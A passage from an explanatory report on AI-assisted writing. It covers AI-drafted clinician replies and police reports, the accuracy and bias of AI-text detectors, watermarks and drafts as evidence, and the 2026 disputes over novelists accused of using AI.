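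Physicians in the Tai-Seale study were not faster when they had access to drafts. They spent more time reading and about the same time replying, and their replies were significantly longer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, reports similar results elsewhere. In real clinics, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. Measured time savings were inconsistent, but many clinicians still felt that the drafts made their work lighter.

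These figures do not show whether a draft shifts a clinician's advice towards its own. Researchers often measure reply length or edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the message sent. Changing "three weeks" to "four weeks" barely affects edit distance but may be the most important edit. A clinician could also delete the whole draft and still mention an X-ray only because the draft had mentioned one.

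A better test would give the same patient message to clinicians with and without a draft and have other doctors compare the advice. In the Tai-Seale study, physicians with access to drafts wrote longer replies than they otherwise would have, which suggests that drafts have some influence. But the added length could come from the pleasantries alone.

A draft's influence on the writer matters more if drafts are often wrong. In simulated tests covered by the systematic review, eye specialists judged between 54% and 90% of a model's answers to patients' messages to be appropriate, depending on the subspecialty. The inappropriate answers mostly gave the wrong recommendation, contained errors or left something out. A clinician who edits only the tone of such an answer will send mistaken advice in their own name.

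Raters think better of the drafts than their low use would suggest. In the studies in the scoping review, raters often judged AI-generated replies to be as complete and clear as clinicians' own, or better, and several studies found them more empathetic. Most of these studies used simulated or anonymised messages, so the raters were probably not the patients waiting for an answer. The ratings also do not measure how patients would feel on learning that AI wrote the sympathetic words. Going by the Japanese experiment on disclosure, the doctor could then seem both less warm and less competent, because a doctor's reply is both a personal message and factual writing.

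The 103-word draft about knee pain ended with a notice that part of the message "was generated automatically" and that a named person had reviewed and edited it. This label is more useful than "written with AI" because the patient learns who answers for the advice. In Goffman's terms, it identifies the principal and shows that the principal is not the only author. The notice is true only if the named person did review the message, and a busy clinician could skip that step without the patient knowing.

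### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

A wrong word in a police report can help send someone to prison. Police officers in Fresno, California, use Axon's Draft One. According to the radio station KVPR (2025), the software transcribes and summarises the audio from an officer's body camera and drafts a report, which the officer can revise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that supporters emphasise the time this could save, and that the officer who attended the incident must still review and finalise the draft.

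The officer has to add what the microphone missed, including what they saw and why they decided to search a car. Those details may decide whether the search was lawful. If the draft contains a fluent sentence at that point, such as "the driver appeared nervous", the officer has to notice that it was inferred from a voice on a recording and check it against what they observed. Dana has to check her email to Sam in the same way, but an officer's mistake could put someone else's liberty at risk.

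Kiowa County Press' *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate emerging practice* notes that officers must sign off on the final version, but the software produces most of the text, structure and formatting. It warns that an error or omission could damage a prosecution or justify a false arrest. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association, quoted by the California State Senate, worries that "police narratives become the default truth". A jury may treat a report's wording as the officer's own recollection, made soon after the event.

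Two American states passed laws on AI-assisted police reports in 2025. According to the digital rights group EFF, Utah's SB 180 requires a disclaimer on any report that contains AI-generated content, and the officer must certify that they checked the report for accuracy. California's SB 524, which the governor signed on 10 October, goes further. According to *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports*, a summary by the law firm LCW, every page must name the AI program and carry a prominent notice that AI wrote all or part of the report. The officer who prepared the report must also sign it.

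That notice is the same whether the software wrote one paragraph of a report or all of it, so a defence lawyer learns very little from it. The records that the California law requires are more informative. The police department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, and must identify the person who created the report and the footage they used. Anyone with access to both versions can then see which words the officer added, changed or left alone, and can compare the final report with the recording.

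EFF reported that Draft One, by design, keeps no log of who wrote what. To comply with the law, a department would have to get Axon to change the software, have officers save the drafts themselves, or stop using the product. Relying on officers seems the weakest option, because the drafts most likely to go missing are those from rushed shifts, when officers are also least likely to have checked the text.

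Even a complete set of drafts would not show what the officer remembered of the incident before reading the software's account. An officer who leaves in "the driver appeared nervous" may have noticed this at the time or may have picked it up from the draft, and the report would be identical either way. Police departments could tell these cases apart by having officers write down what they saw and why they acted before they open the draft, much as ICLR now asks its reviewers for their own assessment. Officers would then have to do some of the writing that the software was meant to do for them.

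## Tests of tools that identify AI writing

In California, a defence lawyer can compare a police report with the software's first draft, but Sam has only Dana's finished email. Readers in his position sometimes use an AI detector, a program that estimates from the text alone whether, or to what extent, a model wrote or edited it. A detector can wrongly report a human-written text as AI-written (a false positive) or an AI-written text as human-written (a miss).

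### How a detector reaches a verdict

Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, divide detectors into two families. Supervised detectors are classifiers trained on many texts labelled "human" or "AI". Zero-shot detectors need no such training, and most run the text through a language model to measure how predictable the words are.

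Predictability is a useful clue because language models mostly choose probable words. The usual measure is perplexity. If a model gives the words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each based on the words before it, then

perplexity = 2^(−(1/n) Σ log₂ pᵢ)

A perplexity of 16 means that, on average, each word was as hard to guess as one of 16 equally likely options. Dana's note has eleven words. Suppose a model gives "mabye" a probability of 1 in 10,000, because hardly anyone writes it, and each of the other ten words 1 in 16. The note's perplexity is then about 29. If "maybe" has a probability of 1 in 20, correcting the typo lowers the perplexity to about 16. The corrected note looks much more like a model's writing, and its perplexity is the same whether a chatbot, an old spelling checker or Dana herself made the correction.

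Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much predictability varies across a text. According to the research group Epoch AI, GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness, while Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers.

Both kinds of detector produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a text counts as AI-written. Raising the cut-off reduces false accusations against human writers but lets more AI text through. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, argue that the choice should depend on which mistake does more harm in a given setting.

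The length of text an error rate applies to also matters. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work* reports that Turnitin, whose detector many schools use, has put its false-positive rate for single sentences at 4%. If such errors were independent, an essay of 30 human-written sentences would have a 71% chance of having at least one flagged. Pangram, which the leading AI conference NeurIPS used to screen submissions, works with longer passages. According to NeurIPS (2026), it splits a document by default into windows of 250 to 350 words, flags those with a probability of AI text above 0.75, and reports the share flagged. A paper can therefore score 100% even if people wrote some of the sentences in every window.

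### How often the leading products are wrong

The leading commercial detectors now rarely flag unedited human writing. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three of them on 495 passages of about 500 words that 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists wrote before 2022. It also tested them on passages generated by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Result | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
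|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged, out of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| AI passages from a plain prompt missed, out of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| AI passages designed to be harder to recognise missed, out of 297 | 30 | 32 | 53 |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction. The last row shows that people can evade detection. Each of the three products missed about a quarter or more of the scientific passages in that group.

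A detector can make no errors on 495 passages and still make some in wider use. One that wrongly flags 6 in every 1,000 human texts would have about a one in twenty chance of passing this test without an error. The test also used five passages from each author, so it is weaker evidence than a test of 495 different writers would be. Published writers may also be easier to distinguish from a model than students are.

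Jabarian and Imas used more varied material, including résumés and restaurant reviews, and report similar results in the August 2025 version of their paper. In each of six genres, the false positive rate was at most 0.75% for Pangram, 2.2% for Originality.ai and 2.4% for GPTZero. An older open-source detector, trained on the output of OpenAI's GPT-2, wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human texts. Evidence that detectors are useless often comes from tests of tools of that generation.

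These rates somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the researchers chose the best cut-off for each detector and genre using the same texts they tested it on. Pangram's was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and a school would not know in advance which cut-off to use. The researchers therefore also propose a "policy cap". An institution decides the highest false-positive rate it will accept, such as 0.5%, adjusts each detector to stay below it, and compares how much AI text each one still catches. Only Pangram met that cap without losing much of its ability to detect AI text. Chicago Booth's summary of the research gives miss rates of 2% to 4% for Pangram and 10% to 40% for Originality.ai, which are higher than those in the August version.

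### Why polished text has no single right label

Each text in these tests came from either a person or a model, but people who use writing assistants produce many texts that come from both. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways this happens. If Dana writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, every word has an identifiable author, and a detector could in principle find the boundary. If she writes a paragraph and asks a model to paraphrase it, every sentence combines her ideas with the model's wording. Even if the model replaced each of her words with a synonym, neither would be the sole author of any sentence.

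Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, tested how detectors respond to human writing polished by AI. They took 300 human-written texts, including blog posts, emails and talks, and had five models polish them to different degrees. They discarded versions whose embedding similarity to the original was below 0.85, which left 14,713 texts, including the originals. For each of twelve detectors, they chose the cut-off that best separated unedited human texts from purely AI-generated ones. The table shows how four detectors responded to texts in which Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, had been asked to make "extremely minor" changes.

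| Detector | Unedited human texts flagged | Lightly polished texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GLTR (research tool) | 6.8% | 52.3% |
| ZeroGPT (commercial) | 3.7% | 32.3% |
| Pangram (commercial) | 0% | 42.6% |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 7.5% | 64.7% |

Detectors flagged text less often when a newer model had polished it. For extremely minor changes, the average rate across detectors was about 45% with Llama 2 and between 25% and 32% with the other models. A student using an outdated free model could therefore be accused when a classmate using a better one is not.

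The detectors also distinguished poorly between light and heavy polishing. One detector flagged 48% of texts with minor changes and 52% of those with major ones. GLTR flagged about 27% of texts polished under a prompt that allowed changes to only 1% of the words. Corrected typos may explain some of these flags, since a few corrections can make a text much more predictable.

Two details make these results less alarming for anyone using a commercial detector today. The cut-offs were low, at 0.01 for Pangram and 0.03 for GPTZero on a scale from 0 to 1, so a faint sign of AI was enough to flag a text. The "extremely minor" polishing was also not always tiny, since GPT-4o's versions had an average edit distance of 0.15 from the originals, where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete rewrite.

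NeurIPS tested a 2026 version of Pangram on 100-word extracts from ten papers that predate ChatGPT. GPT-5.5 changed the extracts in a dozen ways, from proofreading to writing new passages. Pangram flagged none of the extracts after uses that NeurIPS permitted, such as light copy-editing, but did flag clearly forbidden uses, such as generating a passage from a one-sentence plan. This suggests that the newer version is less likely to flag polished text, but ten extracts is a small sample. If Pangram flagged a quarter of all copy-edited texts, it would still pass ten in a row about once in 18 attempts.

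Saha and Feizi call flags on polished texts false positives, which assumes that a polished text still counts as human-written. Pangram flagged 42.6% of the polished texts. Under a rule that bans all AI help, those flags would be correct and the other 57.4% would be misses, but under a rule that permits polishing, the flags would be false accusations against honest writers. The detector's error rate therefore depends on a rule that someone else sets, even though its output is the same.

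Editing by a model also leaves different traces from generation. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared about 45,000 texts that people or models had written from scratch with 273,420 that models had edited. Generated texts used a wider variety of words than human texts and distributed their use more evenly. Editing increased variety only slightly and made the distribution less even. Its main effect was on lexical density, roughly the proportion of words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs. A simple classifier using 14 measures of style separated generated from human text with over 90% accuracy in most conditions, but was much less effective at separating edited from human text. A detector trained only on generated text is therefore poorly suited to Dana's polished email.

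### Scores for the amount of editing

Some researchers have stopped asking whether a text is AI-written and try to estimate how much a model changed it. EditLens, the detector that Thai and colleagues built, gives a whole text one score. Three of its four developers work at Pangram. They collected human-written reviews, stories, news and educational articles from before ChatGPT, then had three models edit them using instructions such as "Make my essay better". For each pair, they measured the distance *d* between the embeddings of the original and the edited version, and converted it to a score from 0 to 1:

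score = (d − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03)

A distance below 0.03 between the original and edited text scores 0, because the researchers reasoned that correcting a typo leaves the text human-written. A distance above 0.15 scores 1, because the model has practically replaced the text. A distance of 0.09 scores 0.5. The researchers then trained a language model to detect AI editing by predicting this score from the edited text alone.

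To test whether the distance measure matched human judgement, the researchers had three people with long experience of AI text compare pairs of edited versions and pick the one with more AI editing. Agreement among the three people and the distance measure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On the main test, EditLens sorted texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for GPTZero and 73% for Pangram's standard detector at the time. The researchers also applied nine preset instructions from the writing assistant Grammarly to the same texts. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, and "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest.

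EditLens does less well on unfamiliar material. Quaremba and colleagues tested it on 16 sets of texts that included several languages and deliberately difficult cases. It scored between 0.31 and 0.75 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. The test was harsh because EditLens was trained on English texts in a few genres, and the task was to recognise machine-generated text in general.

*MIXDETECT* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to estimate, from an edited text alone, which words a model changed and how much. The training labels come from comparing each original with its edited version word by word. Words kept from the original count as unedited. A replacement gets an intensity between 0 and 1, which is higher the more its meaning in context differs from the original word's, and an insertion gets 1. The overall amount of editing, S, is the proportion of changed words, Q, multiplied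 by their average intensity, M.

Different edits can produce the same total score, S, which is the share of words changed or added multiplied by the average intensity of the change. If a model changes 60 words in a 100-word email with an average intensity of 0.2, S is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If it leaves 88 words alone and adds a 12-word promise, S is 0.12 × 1 = 0.12. The first edit may be harmless smoothing, but the second commits the sender to something. EditLens would reduce such differences to one number, while MixDetect can show where the change is.

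Given one AI-edited and one unedited word at random, MixDetect ranks the edited one higher 88.5% of the time. When sorting whole texts into human-written, AI-edited or AI-generated, it scored 0.916 on a combined measure of accuracy, against 0.881 for a smaller version of EditLens. On emails, which neither detector had seen in training, MixDetect scored 0.865 and the smaller EditLens scored 0.674.

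Neither detector measures whether an edit preserves the meaning of the text. EditLens relies on an embedding distance, which would barely reflect a change from "maybe" to "should work". MixDetect doesn't label deleted words, because they don't appear in the edited text, so it would record no edit where Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped "perhaps" from the essay on self-driving cars.

Both detectors usually give AI-generated text a lower score after people edit it. After experts revised AI-generated texts, EditLens's scores fell by an average of 0.33, with drops for 89% of the documents. MixDetect's overall score fell for about two-thirds of documents from the same collection, and for 97% of another set that professional writers had edited. MixDetect's scores hardly changed when people revised human writing. The average score of 86 student essays was 0.011 both before and after the students revised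 them, but 0.594 after a model had edited them.

A middling score is hard to interpret. Dana might have written an email and had a model polish it, or a model might have drafted it and Dana reworked it. Both emails could get the same score, although she supplied the content in the first case and possibly none of it in the second. Thai and colleagues say they aim to measure change, not to assign authorship. Bao and colleagues warn against using their detector as the sole basis for decisions about misconduct.

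### Writers working in a second language

People writing in a second language tend to use a narrower vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their texts more predictable. In an earlier test that Bloomberg describes, detectors flagged more than half of the essays by non-native English students as AI-written. OpenAI has said that concern about such students is one reason it has not released its own detection tool.

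When detectors treat native and non-native writers differently, the cause may be language or something else, such as the subject they write about. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this problem by comparing two versions of the same document. They obtained 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English writers, and the versions corrected by human editors, from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers. Most of the manuscripts date from 2018 to 2022, so almost any AI flag on those is a false positive. The table shows results for some of the 13 public detectors they tested on these older documents.

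| Detector | Original manuscripts flagged | Same manuscripts flagged after human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |

The highest rates reflect the test as much as the detectors. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and counted any score above 0.5 as AI, although some detectors need a very different cut-off. Nobody would deploy a detector at a setting that flags everything.

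Comparing results before and after editing is more informative, because it sets two versions of the same document against the same cut-off. Professional correction made MAGE flag fewer manuscripts and LastDE+ flag more, and for most detectors the effect grew with the amount of editing. The author and ideas stayed the same, so the detectors were responding partly to style. The effect was large enough to matter in practice for only 7 of the 13 detectors. The study included no native speakers for comparison, so it cannot show whether non-native writers fare worse.

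The researchers did not test commercial detectors, so it is unclear how much of the old bias remains in the products that institutions buy. The low false-positive rates for those products come mostly from tests on the work of published writers and collections of online text. Better tests would report results separately for second-language students, who also have the most reason to use an assistant to polish their writing.

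### When a new model appears

Institutions that keep false positives very low may miss much AI text, especially from new models. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba reduce each of 4,000 scientific abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 to key points and write a new abstract from them. They trained detectors on the results and set each detector to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

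Detectors trained on a model's own rewrites caught nearly all of them. Detectors trained only on earlier models from the same company still usually caught more than 85%, but they caught just 26.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the first openly available model in Meta's Muse family. These two models also differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary, as measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence.

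Keeping every old detector in use does not solve the problem, because their false positives accumulate. When the researchers ran 23 detectors together and flagged any abstract that set off at least one, they caught nearly all the AI rewrites but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If each detector had wrongly flagged 1% independently, the total would have been 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%, but the detectors often flagged the same abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

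Pangram showed an extreme form of the same trade-off between flagging human writing and missing AI writing. It flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, but it labelled between 6.5% (GPT-5) and 79.8% (Muse-Glimmer) of a model's rewrites as fully human. It missed 45% of rewrites in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences. Pangram withdrew that version at the end of September 2026, so its successor may do better on Muse-Glimmer and worse on newer models.

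A flag from such a tool is strong evidence that a model was involved, but a verdict of "human" is weak evidence that none was. Here the verdict could also mislead readers about whose ideas the abstracts contained. Pangram missed abstracts worded entirely by a model, but the findings in them were still the scientists' own.

### From an error rate to an accusation

A detector's false-positive rate is the chance that it flags an innocent writer. An editor with a flagged manuscript needs to know the chance that the flagged writer is innocent, which also depends on how many people used AI. If *a* is the share of AI-written manuscripts, *f* the false-positive rate, and *t* the share of AI manuscripts that the detector catches, then

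chance that a flagged author is innocent = (1 − a)f / [(1 − a)f + at]

Suppose a journal screens 1,000 manuscripts, 200 of them AI-written, with a detector that catches 90% of AI-written manuscripts and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. It flags 180 of the AI-written manuscripts and 8 of the 800 human-written ones, so about 4% of the 188 flagged manuscripts are human-written. The table shows how this figure varies.

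| AI-written manuscripts | False-positive rate | AI-written ones flagged | Human-written ones flagged | Chance that a flagged author is innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 1,000 | 5% | 180 | 40 | 18% |
| 200 of 1,000 | 1% | 180 | 8 | 4% |
| 200 of 1,000 | 0.1% | 180 | 0.8 | 0.4% |
| 20 of 1,000 | 5% | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| 20 of 1,000 | 1% | 18 | 9.8 | 35% |
| 20 of 1,000 | 0.1% | 18 | 1 | 5% |

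The same detector can be fairly safe to rely on at a journal where AI writing is common and dangerous in a small class where almost nobody uses AI, because a larger share of its flags in the class will be false. As AI writing spreads, a flag becomes more reliable even if the detector does not improve.

The calculation so far assumes that every manuscript is either AI-written or human-written. Suppose instead that the journal permits AI polishing, and that models drafted 200 of the manuscripts, authors used AI to polish another 300 within the rules, and nobody used AI on the remaining 500. If the detector flags 90% of the AI-drafted manuscripts, 10% of the polished ones and 0.1% of the rest, it flags 180, 30 and about 0.5 respectively. About one in seven flagged authors has then broken no rule, and nearly all of those used an assistant in a way the journal allowed. For such a journal, the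 flag rate on polished text matters far more than the better-known rate on text written without AI, but researchers have measured it much less thoroughly.

The 2026 NeurIPS position paper track received about 970 manuscripts and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar peripheral changes. The AI detector Pangram, on its default settings, gave 273 papers a score of 100%. The organisers then repeated the analysis with windows of about 100 words, so that a small amount of AI text would affect less of the paper. Based on those scores, they rejected 178 papers without appeal and asked for evidence of the authors' own work on another 123.

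Only 77 of the 178 rejections were based on the score alone, which had to be at least 90%. Another 79 papers scored at least 80% and had an author who had submitted several papers as sole author or had another submission rejected. The other 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or made no declaration. Using such facts makes sense under the formula, since they may identify groups in which AI writing is more common. But it also raises the risk for an honest person who wrote several papers alone.

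The organisers ran Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, and none scored 50% or more, which suggests that it rarely flags human writing that AI has not edited. The evidence on permitted copy-editing was the test on ten extracts. A paper faced rejection only if most of its windows scored high, so a few errors would not have been enough, but an author who had a model copy-edit the whole paper would have risked an error in every window.

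Errors matter less to someone estimating how common AI writing is. Pew Research Center (2026), which ran an open version of Pangram on 490,000 English-language web pages, acknowledges that detectors misjudge individual documents. Researchers can check the false-positive rate on pages from before ChatGPT, where Pew Research Center found it to be about 1% for the open version and much lower for the commercial one. If a detector flags a share *o* of pages, the true share is

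a = (o − f) / (t − f)

If a tool flags 6% of pages, catches 90% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, about 5.6% of the pages are AI-written. This calculation corrects the total but does not show which flagged pages are mistakes.

### Watermarks, logs and earlier drafts

Other evidence comes from the process of writing. A developer can add a watermark by changing how the software picks a model's words, so that a program can recognise the output later. In one common design, the software uses the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into two halves, apparently at random, and makes words from one half slightly more likely to be picked. Anyone who knows the rule can repeat the division and count how many words come from the favoured half.

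In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 should come from the favoured half, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. If 140 do, the excess is 5.7 standard deviations, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in a hundred million texts. Dana's eleven-word note is too short to give such strong evidence. Even if all eleven words came from the favoured half, the odds against that happening by chance would be only about 2,000 to 1.

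A strong watermark is good evidence that a particular model chose the wording, but not of who supplied the ideas. A model marks a detailed argument that someone dictated in the same way as an essay it wrote from a one-line prompt. Light proofreading may leave hardly any watermark, because a model that mostly copies the user's words chooses few words itself. A text without a watermark may still be AI-written, because the writer may have used a model that does not add one.

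A provenance record lists the programs that created or changed a file. Software attaches it to the file, often with a digital signature that reveals tampering. The record can show that an assistant worked on a document and when. But people lose the record when they copy the text into an email, and the record alone doesn't show whether the assistant moved a comma or wrote the conclusion.

Keystroke logs record what a person typed, deleted and pasted, and when. Hours of false starts are persuasive evidence that someone worked on the wording, but one large paste is more ambiguous, since the text could have come from a chatbot or from the writer's own notes. Someone can also type out a chatbot's answer by hand. Bhat and colleagues found that autocomplete can influence even the words people type themselves, so ideas that came from the tool may look like the writer's own in a keystroke log.

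Version histories can show a document's text before and after a model changed it. NeurIPS asked authors who appealed to identify a draft from before they used AI, another from just after the heaviest AI editing, and the paper they submitted. They also had to show that the AI edits had added no substance and that people had checked the result. These drafts are better evidence about ideas than a detector's score, because a reader can compare the claims in each one. But they don't show whether the first draft's ideas came from an earlier conversation with a chatbot. To find out, an investigator would also need the chat history, which ICLR will require from its reviewers in 2027.

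Readers can also compare a disputed text with the writer's earlier work, but heavy rewriting weakens this method. Van Nuenen found that most rewritten stories no longer matched their sources in style. Records such as drafts and writing logs favour people who prepared for a challenge or whose software saved drafts automatically. A novelist accused of using AI may have years of notes and drafts to show. A student who wrote an essay by hand and typed up the final version may have only a log that makes the essay look copied.

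## Disputes over who wrote a text

During 2026, several novelists had to use their notes, early drafts and messages to friends as evidence that they had written their own books, because agents, publishers or prize judges suspected that a chatbot had. Much more money was at stake than in Dana's email to Sam, and the press followed the disputes closely enough to show who demanded proof, and from whom.

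### A novel withdrawn by its author's agents

In July 2026 fourteen publishers bid for *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, a debut crime novel by Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at Southern Methodist University. Minotaur Books, part of Macmillan, reportedly offered between $2 million and $2.5 million for it and a second book. Illingworth (2026), in *You Will Be Accused of Using AI*, writes that people who had read the manuscript then began to say it looked like AI writing. On 29 July Falade's agents at Europa Content withdrew the novel.

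According to Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026), Falade's agents emailed publishers that they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved". They did not say that a model had written the book. A *Wall Street Journal* report, carried in The Currency's *AI has plunged the book publishing industry into utter chaos*, also says they could not verify that Falade had written all of it. The agents had asked him about AI while submitting the book and had accepted his answers. According to Illingworth's summary of *The Bookseller*'s report, parts of his account changed at a meeting on 29 July.

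Falade denies the accusation. He told the reporter Jeff Sneider, "I am completely innocent", and complained that rumours had spread but "no one asked me anything". That complaint seems to conflict with the agents' account, though he may have meant that nobody consulted him once the rumours began. According to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), he said that the story, characters and voice were his own, and that he had time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages to show how the book developed.

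The published evidence against him is weak. Illingworth lists the reported complaints about the prose: sentences built on "this, not that", odd metaphors and a flat style. Many human novelists write like this, and readers are poor at recognising AI text from such cues. Nine days after the withdrawal, Illingworth noted that the agency had produced no detector result, drafts or version history. The change in Falade's story may have been more serious, but outsiders can't judge that without knowing what changed.

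The agents said only that they could not authenticate the book, so they did not have to show that AI wrote any of it. Falade then had to prove how he had written a whole novel, and he had no tribunal or appeal where someone neutral could examine his drafts.

The agents and publishers had commercial reasons to act on doubts about who wrote a text. SmarterArticles explains that US copyright law doesn't protect machine-generated material without sufficient human authorship, so a publisher could pay for exclusive rights and then be unable to stop others from copying the text. If a publisher is 95% sure that an author wrote a novel unaided, and would lose a $2 million advance if the author did not, its expected loss is 5% of $2 million, or $100,000, which could wipe out its expected profit. The real loss would usually be smaller, since the passages a person wrote would still be protected. Even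 so, a publisher can sensibly drop a book that it thinks is probably genuine, and the author then loses the whole deal.

### The Goncourt list

*C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was That or Die"), a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, was one of the successes of French publishing in autumn 2026. It won a best-novel prize from the retailer FNAC (Kalache 2026, *Monde du livre*) and was one of sixteen novels on the first list for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary award.

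According to Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026), the dispute began when the owner of an anonymous X account called "Balance ton Claude" (roughly "Expose your Claude") accused Orélien of writing almost the whole novel with AI. An analysis by the detector Pangram seemed to support this. Pangram's developer said he had no doubt that the text contained AI writing, but acknowledged that the result was statistical and somewhat uncertain. Orélien rejected the accusation.

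Journalists then tested Thélyson Orélien's prose themselves and found old plagiarism, according to Bock's *Thélyson Orélien, de "phénomène littéraire" à polémique sur l'IA* (2026). He later admitted copying passages in a 2012 short story and a 2013 opinion piece, both published about a decade before ChatGPT, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale* (2026). The copying may reasonably make people less inclined to take his word, but it is not evidence about how he wrote the novel.

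In an interview reported in franceinfo's *L'écrivain Thélyson Orélien accusé d'avoir utilisé une IA*, Philippe Claudel, president of the Académie Goncourt, at first urged people to be "very careful". On 25 September, however, the academy removed Orélien's novel from its list. The Agence France-Presse report in Noovo Info's *L'Académie Goncourt retire le roman de Thélyson Orélien de sa sélection* (2026) gives both the plagiarism and the AI accusations as reasons, so it is unclear whether the academy would have acted on the AI accusation alone. According to Yaktu, the academy said in its statement that the book was "in all likelihood" very largely the product of AI.

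Claudel defended the decision a month later in RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026), whose title quotes him as saying that everything pointed the same way, whichever detector was used. Agreement between detectors is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses, because detectors tend to respond to the same features of a text. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors on scientific abstracts and found that they often made the same mistakes. Researchers have also tested the leading detectors mainly on English, and this novel is in French.

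Orélien's Quebec publisher, Éditions du Boréal, instead suspended promotion of the novel but helped him assemble evidence that he had written it without AI. CP24's *Quebec author abandons effort to document novel’s origins amid AI allegations* (2026), a Canadian Press report, said on 17 October that Orélien had decided to stop gathering evidence. Boréal respected the decision but would have preferred to give definitive answers. Sales had slowed, but the publisher expected a new printing the following week.

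Four days later Boréal ended its relationship with Orélien. The publisher said new information showed that AI had been used in writing the novel, although he had assured it several times that he had never used AI (statement quoted by the Swiss news agency ATS in La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l’IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur*, 2026). Boréal would not reprint the novel or publish his other books. RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026) reported the next day that Orélien still denied using AI and maintained that he had written the book.

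Legouge (2026), in *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score*, reports that the publisher, Boréal, found its evidence in the metadata of working documents, which contained traces of AI. Metadata is the information software stores in a file about how and when someone made it. Legouge points out that the traces do not show what the AI did.

The academy said that AI had probably produced most of the book. Boréal, the publisher, said that AI had played some part in the writing, and Orélien, the author, said that he had not used it. If Boréal read the files correctly, they contradict Orélien's denial but give only limited support to the academy's much larger claim. The files surfaced almost four weeks after the academy had acted, so it can't have relied on them.

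### Eleven drafts and a notebook

In November 2026 another debut novelist, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, did produce her drafts. She had sold *Wild Horse Country*, a love story set at a mustang sanctuary in Nevada, to publishers in several countries, and an American deal was close. According to *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (Friedman, 2026), a British publisher then ran the manuscript through Pangram and raised concerns. The publisher was reportedly Cornerstone, part of Penguin Random House UK.

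Mertens's agent, Sara O'Keefe, wrote to colleagues on the day she heard about it. Kathleen Schmidt reproduced part of the letter, taken from Sneider's newsletter, in a note on Substack. O'Keefe wrote that Mertens had shown her eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plotting plans, but there was still "a significant question-mark over the novel". When O'Keefe took her on, Mertens had said categorically that she had not used AI, and the agency's contract prohibited it. O'Keefe dropped Mertens as a client in the same letter.

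Sneider tried to reach both women and got no reply. The publicly known evidence therefore consists of a detector result that the publisher has not released, Mertens's earlier denial, and drafts that outsiders have not seen.

Foster (2026), in *An AI Detector Cost a Debut Novelist Her Agent*, considers this an injustice. Two other detectors had not flagged the manuscript, and Foster asks what would count as proof if drafts, a notebook and two clean results do not. The clean results deserve some weight, but how much depends on which detectors were used and how often they miss text that a model has revised.

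Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, argues that drafts prove little either way about who wrote a text. A writer may give a model all the notes and drafts for a stalled book and work through it in conversation, asking for a fix to a plot hole or a better ending, rather than request a whole novel at once, as people imagine. Such a writer would have a genuine notebook and genuine drafts. Good notes also make the model more useful. Friedman therefore advises writers not to make a special effort to keep records they would not otherwise have kept.

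Illingworth gives the opposite advice, calling version history the strongest evidence a writer can have, because nobody can fake three weeks of edits after an accusation. This addresses the suspicion that the writer forged the drafts, but not Friedman's imagined case, in which the writer forged nothing.

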